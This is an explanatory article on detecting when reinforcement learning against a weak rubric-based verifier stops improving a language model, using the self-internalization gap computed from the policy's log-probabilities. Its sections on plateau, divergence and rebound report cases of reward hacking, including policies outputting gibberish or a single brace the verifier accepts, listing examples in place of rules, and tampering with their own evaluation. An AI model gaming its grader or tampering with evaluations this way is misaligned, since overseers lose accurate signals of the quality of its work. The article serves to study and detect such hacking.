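# Using a model's own log-probabilities to detect when RL against a weak reward has stopped improving it

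## What does it mean for training to stop improving the model while its reward still rises?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task. A grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use RL after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, to improve its mathematics, programming or answers to medical questions. For some of these tasks a program can do the grading, for instance by comparing a final answer with an answer key. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For open-ended questions the grader is often another language model.

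RL teaches the model to produce whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. The reward can therefore keep rising after the model's answers have stopped improving, or even while they get worse. This matters because someone has to decide when to end the run and which saved version of the model to keep. Scoring the answers with a better grader would settle both questions, but better graders cost more, and for some tasks none exists. A cheaper option is to look at the probabilities the model itself assigns to text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) introduced one such measure, the self-internalization gap.

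### Policies and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it generates a response by drawing one token after another. RL researchers call the model being trained the policy. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

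The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it. Such products become tiny very quickly, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of the response "Cool the burn" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The probability of the whole response is their product, 0.1. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. Dividing by three gives a per-token log-probability of −0.77. We divide by length because a long response has more negative terms than a short one, so its total tends to be lower even if the text is natural. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the text is more predictable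 under the policy.

Two further quantities come from the same ingredients. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses, and it is zero when the policy always gives the same one:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$, and it is zero only when they are equal:

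$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the KL divergence. The KL formula is the expected value of $\log p(y) - \log q(y)$ over responses drawn from $p$, so sampling from $p$ and computing log-probabilities under both distributions is enough to estimate it. Neither formula includes a measure of response quality.

### How a reward changes the policy

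Most of the experiments described below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses (16 in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues) and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group, in the form that Gupta and Joshi (2026) give in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader errors:

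$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $A_i$ is the response's advantage, $G$ is the size of the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An update raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. If all the responses get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group. The usual version also limits how far a single update can move a probability and subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from a fixed copy of the model.

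GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, so only differences within the group matter. A grader that overscores every response by the same amount does no harm here, but one that overscores only some of them does. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

### Rubrics and lenient grading

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. A verifier, here a language model, reads the response and marks each criterion $k$ as met ($g_k = 1$) or not met ($g_k = 0$). Criteria with positive weight $w_k$ describe what the response should contain, and those with negative weight describe faults. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

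$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a response meets the good criteria and avoids the bad ones.

Suppose a prompt asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has two criteria. The first requires the response to recommend cool running water and say how long to use it, and the second requires it to explain when to see a doctor. Response A recommends cool running water for twenty minutes but doesn't mention doctors. Response B recommends cool running water without saying how long, and explains when to see a doctor. A strict verifier and a lenient one agree on response A, but the lenient one wrongly gives response B full credit for the first criterion.

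| Criterion | Weight | A, either verifier | B, strict verifier | B, lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water, and for how long | 5 | met | not met | met |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | not met | met | met |
| Recommends ice or butter | −2 | not met | not met | not met |
| **Reward** | | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If these two responses form the group, their average reward under the strict verifier is 0.6 and the update favours A. The lenient verifier's one wrong mark raises the average to 0.85 and makes the update favour B instead. The policy then moves towards leaving out the duration while its average reward rises.

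Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the verifier in their experiments to mark a multi-part criterion as met only if the response satisfied every part, but it still sometimes credited responses that satisfied only some of them. Across four training runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier newly credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 32.9% of these cases, the verifier had accepted one required element and overlooked another. This was the largest single type of error, though the exact share is somewhat uncertain because language models classified the cases.

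### Training reward, reference reward and the goal

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The training reward is the training verifier's score, which the algorithm optimises the policy to raise. The reference reward is the score that a stronger grader gives to the same responses, and it does not affect training. The goal is what the developer actually wants, such as sound medical advice, and it is not defined by a formula.

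In their main experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues trained against either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference reward came from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted only verdicts on which all three agreed. Both rewards used the same prompts, responses, rubrics and weights, so any difference between them must come from the graders. Before any RL, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel's majority withheld on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%.

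Those error rates describe the policy before training, and training changes what the verifier has to judge. Among the criteria that the weak verifier had just begun crediting the policy with meeting, the share that the panel unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65% over the medical run and from 63% to 75% over the science run. With the strong verifier, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

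The reference reward is a better proxy for quality than the training reward, but it is still a proxy. The rubric may leave things out, and even perfect grading against it would miss them. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the strong-verifier medical model with the same model before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

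Reward hacking is the general term for raising the training reward in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) defines it as optimising for the verifier's acceptance criteria rather than the intended task, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies it by a rising average reward while performance on the intended task declines. A policy can also stop improving without getting worse, and a developer paying for the run would want to know that too.

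### Plateau, divergence and rebound

Grader errors do not always lead to hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* describes two competing accounts. In one, RLVR is robust to false credit and any hacking comes from the model's earlier training. In the other, RL actively amplifies hacking. Gupta and Joshi argue that much of the apparent conflict goes away once studies separate random errors from errors that the policy can learn to trigger. In one experiment they review, researchers flipped the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and a Qwen2.5-7B model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% without flips. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted responses containing "python", a trigger the policy could learn to write, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a checker without this error.

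For errors that a policy can exploit, Gupta and Joshi distinguish three patterns. In a plateau the true reward stalls while the training reward rises. In a divergence the true reward falls while the training reward rises. In a rebound, hacking fails, retreats and later succeeds. ("True reward" in the experiments means some stricter grader's score, which is to say a reference reward.)

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a plateau. The model was given descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The training verifier checked only whether the output labelled the given trains correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains passed. A stricter verifier renamed the trains and checked again, so a real rule still passed but a list failed. The two rewards rose together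 until about step 250. After that the training reward kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In a second run, identical except that the stricter verifier supplied the reward, the two scores were almost the same, which is good evidence that the lax checking caused the gap. The paper says the rewards "diverge", but this is a plateau in the vocabulary above because the stricter score did not fall.

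In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to recognise correct mathematical answers and used it, together with a rule-based checker, to train Qwen2.5-7B. At each checkpoint, they also had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions. Around iteration 450, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's score, which fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. This weakness had not shown up on an ordinary accuracy test, where fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

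*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports the rebound in a programming environment deliberately built to let the policy tamper with its own evaluation. Two small models tried tampering within about the first ten steps, mostly failed, and went back to solving the problems. The problems were hard, and honest solutions earned little. From about step 25, both models tampered again, this time successfully, and tampering came to dominate training. The pattern held over five random seeds for each model. With easier problems, one of the models kept solving them honestly and never rebounded.

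Rebound describes how the hacking changes over time, while plateau and divergence describe reward curves, so one run can show both a rebound and a divergence. A rebound is also hard to catch by monitoring. A check at step 20 would have found honest attempts, shortly before the hacking took over.

### Why the training reward cannot choose the stopping point

Early stopping is an old machine learning remedy for training that goes on too long. The developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, measures each on something that training does not optimise, and keeps the one that scores best. This works only if the measure falls, or at least flattens, when the model stops improving.

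In the weak-verifier medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, the model's score on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 before training to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about 19% of its gain (the paper's text gives 25%, but its table of scores gives the lower figure). Yet in all four main runs, the training reward peaked at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation interval of it. Stopping there was roughly right with the strong verifier but far too late with the weak one. A developer who follows the training reward keeps the final checkpoint in both cases and can't tell from the reward whether the run has gone on too long.

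Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found something similar when they deliberately replaced between 0% and 90% of the training labels with wrong ones. For a Llama model learning mathematics, the training-reward curves stayed close together at every level of corruption, but test performance dropped once at least half of the labels were wrong. They suspect that the model was memorising the wrong labels.

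The training reward is somewhat informative when the grader is right. With correct labels and only eight training problems, Rahman and colleagues found that most of the benefit arrived before the reward levelled off. One Qwen model had gained 29.7 points on a mathematics benchmark by then, and it gained at most 1.5 points afterwards. So a flat reward can be a reasonable sign that little remains to learn. A rising reward is ambiguous, because the policy could be improving or exploiting its grader.

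Keeping more detailed records of a training run may not show when the model stops improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows theoretically that, in the setting it analyses, even the complete record of a run gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted responses and can leave correctness impossible to determine. The paper's remedy is to buy correctness labels for some responses. The policy's log-probabilities cost far less than these labels, and a developer can compute them at any checkpoint, including for contexts that never occur in training, such as a prompt with the rubric written into it. It is an open question whether they can show when the model stops improving, since their definition doesn't refer to quality.

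## How is the self-internalization gap computed, and what does it measure?

Mahmoud and colleagues use the rubric to bring response quality into the measure. During training, only the verifier receives the rubric, and the policy answers from the user's prompt alone. At evaluation time, a developer can add the rubric to the policy's context and sample responses. If the policy follows instructions reasonably well, these responses will come closer to meeting the rubric's criteria. The self-internalization gap compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric in its context. If the two probabilities are nearly the same, the policy has internalised the criteria, in the sense that it behaves by default much as it does when given them.

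### The procedure

The calculation has four steps, which the developer repeats at every checkpoint.

1. Take 300 evaluation prompts and write each one's rubric into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's message.
2. Sample 10 responses per prompt from this rubric-conditioned policy, which gives 3,000 responses.
3. Score every response twice with the same checkpoint, once with the rubric in the context and once with only the user's prompt. Scoring generates no new text. The model processes the finished response and returns each token's log-probability.
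4. Average the log-probabilities over each response's tokens, subtract the rubric-conditioned average from the prompt-only average, and take the mean of these differences over all 3,000 responses.

Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at checkpoint $t$, $C_i$ the rubric for prompt $x_i$, and $y_{ij}$ the $j$-th response that the rubric-conditioned policy writes for that prompt. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, the gap is

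$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{300 \times 10} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\log \pi_t(y_{ij} \mid x_i) - \log \pi_t(y_{ij} \mid x_i, C_i)}{|y_{ij}|}$$

The gap is normally negative, because text written with the rubric is usually more probable when the rubric is present. It moves towards zero as the two policies become more alike.

The system prompt describes the policy as a careful, helpful assistant whose answer will be evaluated against hidden criteria, with instructions to follow them closely without mentioning them, but to remain truthful and safe if a criterion would require otherwise. A numbered list of the criteria follows, without their weights. The prompt-only context has no system instruction, so the gap captures the effect of this whole block, including the general request to be careful. Repeating the measurement with the same instructions but another prompt's criteria would show how much of the gap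 comes from the rubric itself.

The plain list works because every criterion in these datasets has a positive weight. A penalised criterion such as "Recommends ice or butter" would need rewording, or it would appear as something an ideal answer should cover. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by using separate lists for what the response should and should not do. Its setup is similar, except that it uses the rubric-conditioned model as a teacher for training.

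### A worked example

In the burn example, the rubric requires the answer to say how long to cool the burn. With the rubric in its context, the policy writes "Cool it for twenty minutes", which we treat as five tokens. The table gives invented probabilities for each token at an early and a later checkpoint. We keep the text fixed to make the change easier to follow, but in a real measurement the later checkpoint would generate its own responses.

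| Token | Early, with rubric | Early, prompt only | Later, with rubric | Later, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| for | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| twenty | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| minutes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Sum of log-probabilities** | −2.23 | −5.00 | −1.89 | −2.54 |
| **Per token** | −0.45 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.51 |

This response contributes −1.00 − (−0.45) = −0.55 to the gap at the early checkpoint and −0.51 − (−0.38) = −0.13 at the later one. About three quarters of the difference at either checkpoint comes from the word "for", where the answer starts to give a duration. Without the rubric's instruction to give a duration, the early policy rarely gives one, while the later policy does about half the time.

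Suppose training continues against the lenient verifier, which doesn't require a duration, and the prompt-only probability of "for" falls back to 0.2. If nothing else changes, the response's contribution becomes −0.31. The training reward might still be rising, but the gap has widened again. Mahmoud and colleagues look for this kind of reversal when they choose a checkpoint.

The gap is only a useful measure if the rubric-conditioned policy keeps writing the duration. Both sets of probabilities come from the checkpoint being examined, so the standard of comparison can change during training. The gap would also close if the policy got worse at using the rubric, and it would be zero from the start for a model that ignored its system prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had their reference panel grade rubric-conditioned responses throughout the two weak-verifier runs. In the medical run,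 the average score stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, far above the scores of prompt-only responses, so a collapse in the quality of rubric-conditioned responses is unlikely to explain the change in the gap there.

### Why the gap estimates a KL divergence

For one prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ with the rubric in the context and $q(y)$ its probability without the rubric. The procedure draws $y$ from $p$ and computes $\log q(y) - \log p(y)$. Leaving out the division by length for now, the expected value of this difference is the KL formula with its sign reversed:

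$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log q(y) - \log p(y)\right] = -\sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = -\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The negative of the gap therefore estimates the KL divergence from the rubric-conditioned policy to the prompt-only policy. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that an exact calculation would have to cover infinitely many possible responses.

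The expected difference can't be positive. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right] \le \log 1 = 0$$

The second inequality holds because weighting $q(y)/p(y)$ by $p(y)$ leaves just $q(y)$, and probabilities add up to at most one.

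This holds only on average. The difference is positive for any single response that is more probable without the rubric than with it. The average over a small sample can also be positive, which is why Amini and colleagues warn that the simple sampling method sometimes gives a negative estimate of a quantity that is never negative. With 3,000 responses this is unlikely unless the two policies are already very close.

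### What sampling with the rubric leaves out

The two directions of KL divergence are sensitive to different failures. $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is large when the prompt-only policy assigns little probability to responses that the rubric-conditioned policy often generates. It is much less sensitive when the prompt-only policy generates responses that the rubric-conditioned policy rarely does. Bablani and colleagues use the standard distillation terms, forward and reverse KL, for a student model trained to imitate a teacher. Forward KL averages over the teacher's responses and pushes the student to cover all of them. Reverse KL averages over the student's responses and pushes it to concentrate on text to which the teacher assigns high probability. The gap corresponds to forward KL, with the rubric-conditioned policy as the teacher.

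Suppose 60% of the prompt-only policy's responses are the same sort it writes with the rubric, and the other 40% are gibberish. With the rubric, it writes gibberish only once in a million responses. Nearly every response the procedure samples is therefore sensible, and the prompt-only policy gives it 0.6 times the probability that the rubric-conditioned policy does. The log difference is −0.51 for the whole response, which is a gap of about −0.001 per token if the response is 500 tokens long. That gap looks almost perfect, even though 40% of the prompt-only policy's responses are gibberish. The KL divergence in the other direction is about 4.9 for the whole response, nearly ten times the size of the log difference, and it would be larger still if gibberish were even rarer with the rubric.

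The numbers are extreme, but they illustrate a real limitation. The procedure never scores the responses that users receive, which the policy writes from the prompt alone. It measures whether the rubric's content has become likely, and it detects bad behaviour mainly when that behaviour takes probability away from better responses.

Bablani and colleagues give some idea of how much the two policies differ before training. They used 213 medical prompts with physician-written rubrics and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model in Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. The average KL divergence was 0.373 nats (natural-log units) per token, and a difference of that size corresponds to a factor of about 1.45 in a token's probability. The average fell to 0.326 when they left out the first and last tenth of each response, where greetings and sign-offs tend to appear.

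The 0.326 figure does not measure the gap itself, because the text came from the prompt-only model. The choice of text may not matter much, since Bablani and colleagues got 0.313 when they repeated the measurement on reference answers from the dataset, again without the beginnings and endings. But the reference answers were not sampled from the rubric-conditioned model either, so a starting gap of a few tenths of a nat is only a plausible guess for this model.

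### What dividing by length changes

Mahmoud and colleagues write that the gap is at most zero in expectation by construction. As shown above, this is correct for the log-probabilities of whole responses, but it is not strictly correct once we divide each response's difference by that response's length. In a counterexample that is not from their paper, a policy has only two possible responses to a prompt, one with a single token and one with ten.

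| Response | Tokens | Probability with rubric | Probability, prompt only | Log difference, whole response | Log difference per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.59 | +0.59 |
| Long | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | −0.16 |
| **Expected value** | | | | **−0.51** | **+0.21** |

The whole-response average is necessarily negative. But dividing by length shrinks the long response's large negative difference by a factor of ten and leaves the short response's positive difference unchanged, so the expected gap is +0.21 even though the two policies differ greatly.

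If $D$ is the whole-response difference and $n$ is the length, the general relation is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D}{n}\right] = \mathbb{E}[D]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\right] + \mathrm{Cov}\left(D, \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The first term is never positive. The covariance is positive when the prompt-only policy favours shorter responses than the rubric-conditioned policy does. In the example, the two terms are −0.28 and +0.49. The prompt-only policy probably does favour shorter responses in practice, since a rubric mostly lists things to include. But answers to the same medical question will rarely differ tenfold in length, so positive gaps should be rare. A more realistic problem is that the covariance could change as training changes response lengths, and part of the change in the gap would then be unrelated to KL divergence.

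There are two easy ways to avoid this. One is to add up the differences for all the responses and divide once by the total number of tokens, which gives −0.51 / 5.5 = −0.09 in the example. The result can't be positive in expectation, but long responses count for more. The other is to adapt an estimator that Amini and colleagues propose. It computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position, instead of using only the log-probability of the sampled token. Each of these terms is zero or more, so averaging them over a response of any length can't give the wrong sign. For whole responses, this estimator also has no more variance than the simple one. It works on the same samples but requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

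Neither correction would remove a separate effect of length. If "Cool it for twenty minutes" continued with five more tokens that were equally probable with and without the rubric, its contribution at the early checkpoint would halve from −0.55 to −0.28, even though the policy would be no better at giving the duration. Longer answers with more such tokens can therefore narrow the gap without any improvement in the policy.

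Mahmoud and colleagues considered a similar objection, that response length drives the gap. Responses in the medical runs grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak verifier and 2.8 times with the strong one, so if length drove the gap, it should have closed more steadily in the weak-verifier run. Instead, it closed more steadily in the strong-verifier run. This is good evidence that length isn't the main reason the runs differed. Length could still have affected the size of the gap within each run, so it would help developers to plot response length alongside the gap.

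### What the method needs

Computing the gap requires a rubric for each evaluation prompt, but no verifier, reference answers, human labels or second model. Anyone training with rubric rewards already has rubrics, but a developer whose reward comes from unit tests or an answer key would have to write them or find a substitute. Developers also need the log-probabilities of a response under a context other than the one that produced it. These are easy to get with access to the model's weights, but may be impossible to get through a commercial interface that returns only text.

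Measuring the gap at one checkpoint takes 3,000 generated responses and 6,000 scorings. Generation is slower because the model produces tokens one at a time, whereas it scores all the tokens of a finished response together. For comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues sampled about a million responses during training, making five passes over 12,519 medical prompts with 16 responses per prompt in each pass. Measuring the gap at 20 checkpoints, roughly one every 25 steps, would take 60,000 responses, or 6% of that number. The share of total compute is probably lower, since training also has to update the weights and run the verifier.

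The average estimates $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ only if the responses are sampled from $p$, the distribution whose log-probabilities enter the formula. Developers often generate text at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or with top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. Either setting draws the responses from a different distribution, so the safe choice is temperature 1 with no tokens excluded.

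### When sampling and scoring software disagree

RL systems usually generate text with an inference engine, a program built for speed, and compute updates with a separate training engine. The two engines give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. This causes a problem if a developer skips the rubric-conditioned scoring and instead uses the log-probabilities that the inference engine can report as it samples, while running the prompt-only scoring in the training engine.

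The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Two engines may order their additions differently. A single engine may also change the order depending on how many requests it processes at once, so a response's log-probability can depend on how busy the server is.

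Most of these errors are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) found a small average difference while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, though the log-probabilities of some individual tokens differed by nearly 1.0. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) found a discrepancy of about 0.02 nats per token when the inference engine stored numbers in 8 bits to save memory, and less than 0.001 when it used 16 bits. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that large disagreements were much more common in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, than in an ordinary model. This is partly because a rounding error can send a token to different subnetworks in the two engines.

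If the rubric-conditioned score comes from the inference engine and the prompt-only score from the training engine, the measured difference for a response is

$$\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{\text{train}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}_{\text{infer}} = \left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{\text{train}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}_{\text{train}}\right) + \left(\ell^{\text{cond}}_{\text{train}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}_{\text{infer}}\right)$$

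where $\ell$ is a per-token log-probability. The first bracket is the difference we want, and the second is the mismatch between the engines. The mismatch will usually be negative, because text sampled from one distribution tends to have a lower log-probability under another. It therefore makes the gap look wider than it is. An error of 0.02 is small next to a starting gap of a few tenths, but it could exceed the change from one checkpoint to the next once the gap has nearly stopped moving.

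A constant error would do little harm because it would shift every checkpoint equally without moving the peak. Li and colleagues found that the rounding discrepancy stayed roughly constant, but their runs lasted only 40 steps and used two small models on an arithmetic game.

The mismatch may not stay constant in a longer run. Yu and colleagues show that the same disagreement between engines, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$), has more effect on tokens the model is unsure about. A disagreement of 0.1 in log-odds changes a token's log-probability by about 0.05 if the training engine gives the token a probability of 0.5, but by only 0.001 if the probability is 0.99. So if the policy becomes more confident during training, the mismatch shrinks and the measured gap drifts towards zero for purely numerical reasons.

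Old weights can cause a larger error. In some RL systems, the inference engine keeps generating with an earlier version of the policy while the training engine updates it. In one such run, Li and colleagues found an average difference of 0.15 nats per token after 11 steps. Using the same saved checkpoint for sampling and for both scorings avoids this error.

Scoring both contexts with the same engine, at the same precision and batch size, removes the second bracket from the equation. Rounding in the sampler then affects only which responses it draws. The developer should also pass on the original tokens rather than the decoded text, because tokenizing the text again can produce a different sequence. These precautions add one extra scoring per response, which takes little compute compared with generating it.

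## How well did the gap find the stopping point?

In each of six training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the checkpoint where the gap was closest to zero with the checkpoint where the panel's reference reward was highest. We call both points peaks, because the gap is normally negative and so is highest when it is closest to zero. If the gap works as a stopping signal, its peak should fall at or near the peak of the reference reward.

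### The six runs

The four main runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used rubrics from RubricHub, a public dataset. Two runs used medical prompts and two used science prompts. In each domain, the verifier that supplied the reward was GPT-4o-mini for one run and GPT-OSS-120B for the other. The other training settings were identical, so any difference between the two runs in a domain comes from the verifier or from chance.

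To choose the verifiers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared seven candidate graders with the panel's majority verdict on responses to 1,000 prompts per domain. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains, almost as often as GPT-5. Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so if we take the panel as the standard, even the strong verifier made noticeably more errors than the panel members.

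The remaining two runs repeated the 7B medical run with the weak verifier, but started from the 14B and 32B versions of the same model. That 7B run ended at step 475, the 14B run at step 450 and the 32B run at step 400. The researchers measured the gap and both rewards on 300 evaluation prompts, at checkpoints 25 steps apart.

### Where the peaks fell

| Model and domain | Training verifier | Reference reward peaks | Gap peaks | Reference reward falls afterwards? |
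|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, medical | weak | step 250 | step 250 | yes |
| 7B, science | weak | mid-run | mid-run | barely |
| 7B, medical | strong | near the end | near the end | no clear fall |
| 7B, science | strong | near the end | near the end | no clear fall |
| 14B, medical | weak | step 200 | step 200 | yes |
| 32B, medical | weak | step 400 | step 325 | unknown, the run ended |

In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. It kept closing almost until the end of training with the strong verifier, but only until around the middle of the run with the weak one, after which it flattened or widened. The training reward peaked at or next to the last checkpoint with either verifier.

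"Within 100 steps" is a loose standard for runs of this length. The 7B medical run had 19 checkpoints after the start of training, and nine of them were within 100 steps of the reference peak, so a checkpoint picked at random would meet the standard almost half the time. The exact matches in the 7B and 14B medical runs are more impressive, because a random pick would have only about a 5% chance of matching in each.

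The two strong-verifier runs are a useful control. A measure that always turned halfway through training would look good in the weak-verifier runs by coincidence, but it would give a false alarm in these two. The gap gave no false alarm. However, these runs can't show that the gap is better than the training reward, because both measures peaked late and either would have led to a sensible stopping point.

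The gap peaked well before the end in all four runs with the weak verifier and in neither of the two with the strong one. If the timing of the peak were unrelated to the verifier, the chance that the two late peaks would both fall in the strong-verifier runs would be 1 in 15. This is suggestive but not conclusive, especially because three of the four weak-verifier runs used the same prompts.

The 32B run is harder to interpret. The gap peaked at step 325, but the reference reward was highest at step 400, the last checkpoint. The peak in the gap could have been an early warning of a later decline in the reference reward, or a false alarm. Training for another 100 or 200 steps would have helped to distinguish these. Stopping at step 325 would have made little difference in this run, since the reference reward was almost as high there as at step 400.

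### The curves behind the peaks

As a check from outside the training data, Mahmoud and colleagues had both 7B medical models answer the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations every 50 steps. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the physicians' rubrics. The table shows these scores next to the reference rewards for the two 7B runs with the weak verifier.

| Step | Reference reward, medical, weak verifier | Reference reward, science, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
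|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2457 | 0.3023 | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |
| 50 | 0.2989 | 0.3065 | 0.2445 | 0.2447 |
| 100 | 0.3316 | 0.3295 | 0.2545 | 0.2660 |
| 150 | 0.3578 | 0.3393 | 0.2752 | 0.2851 |
| 200 | 0.3647 | 0.3531 | 0.2925 | 0.3029 |
| 250 | 0.3789 | 0.3572 | 0.2907 | 0.3070 |
| 300 | 0.3693 | 0.3432 | 0.2820 | 0.3173 |
| 350 | 0.3792 | 0.3550 | 0.2847 | 0.3190 |
| 400 | 0.3645 | 0.3470 | 0.2797 | 0.3134 |
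| 450 | 0.3597 | 0.3525 | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

With the weak verifier, the HealthBench score declined after step 200, but with the strong verifier it reached 0.3190 at step 350 and stayed close to that level. The gap in the weak-verifier run peaked at step 250, where the HealthBench score was 0.2907. Stopping there would have kept 98% of the largest HealthBench gain, compared with 81% at step 450. This is probably the best evidence for using the gap to choose a stopping point, because the gap is computed without the HealthBench rubrics or grader.

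At step 450, the weak-verifier model was 0.0386 behind the strong-verifier model. A perfect stopping signal would have recovered 0.0152 of that, or about two fifths, by ending training at the best checkpoint, so a better verifier would have helped more.

### What a correlation of 0.97 is worth

Mahmoud and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation between the gap and the reference reward of 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four main runs, and of at least 0.96 across the three model sizes. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. These high values are much weaker evidence than they seem that the gap can find the stopping point.

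Most of the reference reward's variation comes from its rise at the start of training, when nearly everything about the policy is changing. Any other curve that rises early and then levels off will therefore correlate highly with it, whatever happens near the peak.

We can check this with a curve that has nothing to do with the model. Let $s$ be the training step and take

$$f(s) = 1 - e^{-s/100}$$

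This curve rises quickly, levels off and never turns down. Its correlation with the reference rewards in the table is 0.98 for the medical run and 0.94 for the science run. So a formula that depends only on the step number correlates with the reference rewards about as well as the gap does, even though a developer who used it to choose a checkpoint would always choose the last one.

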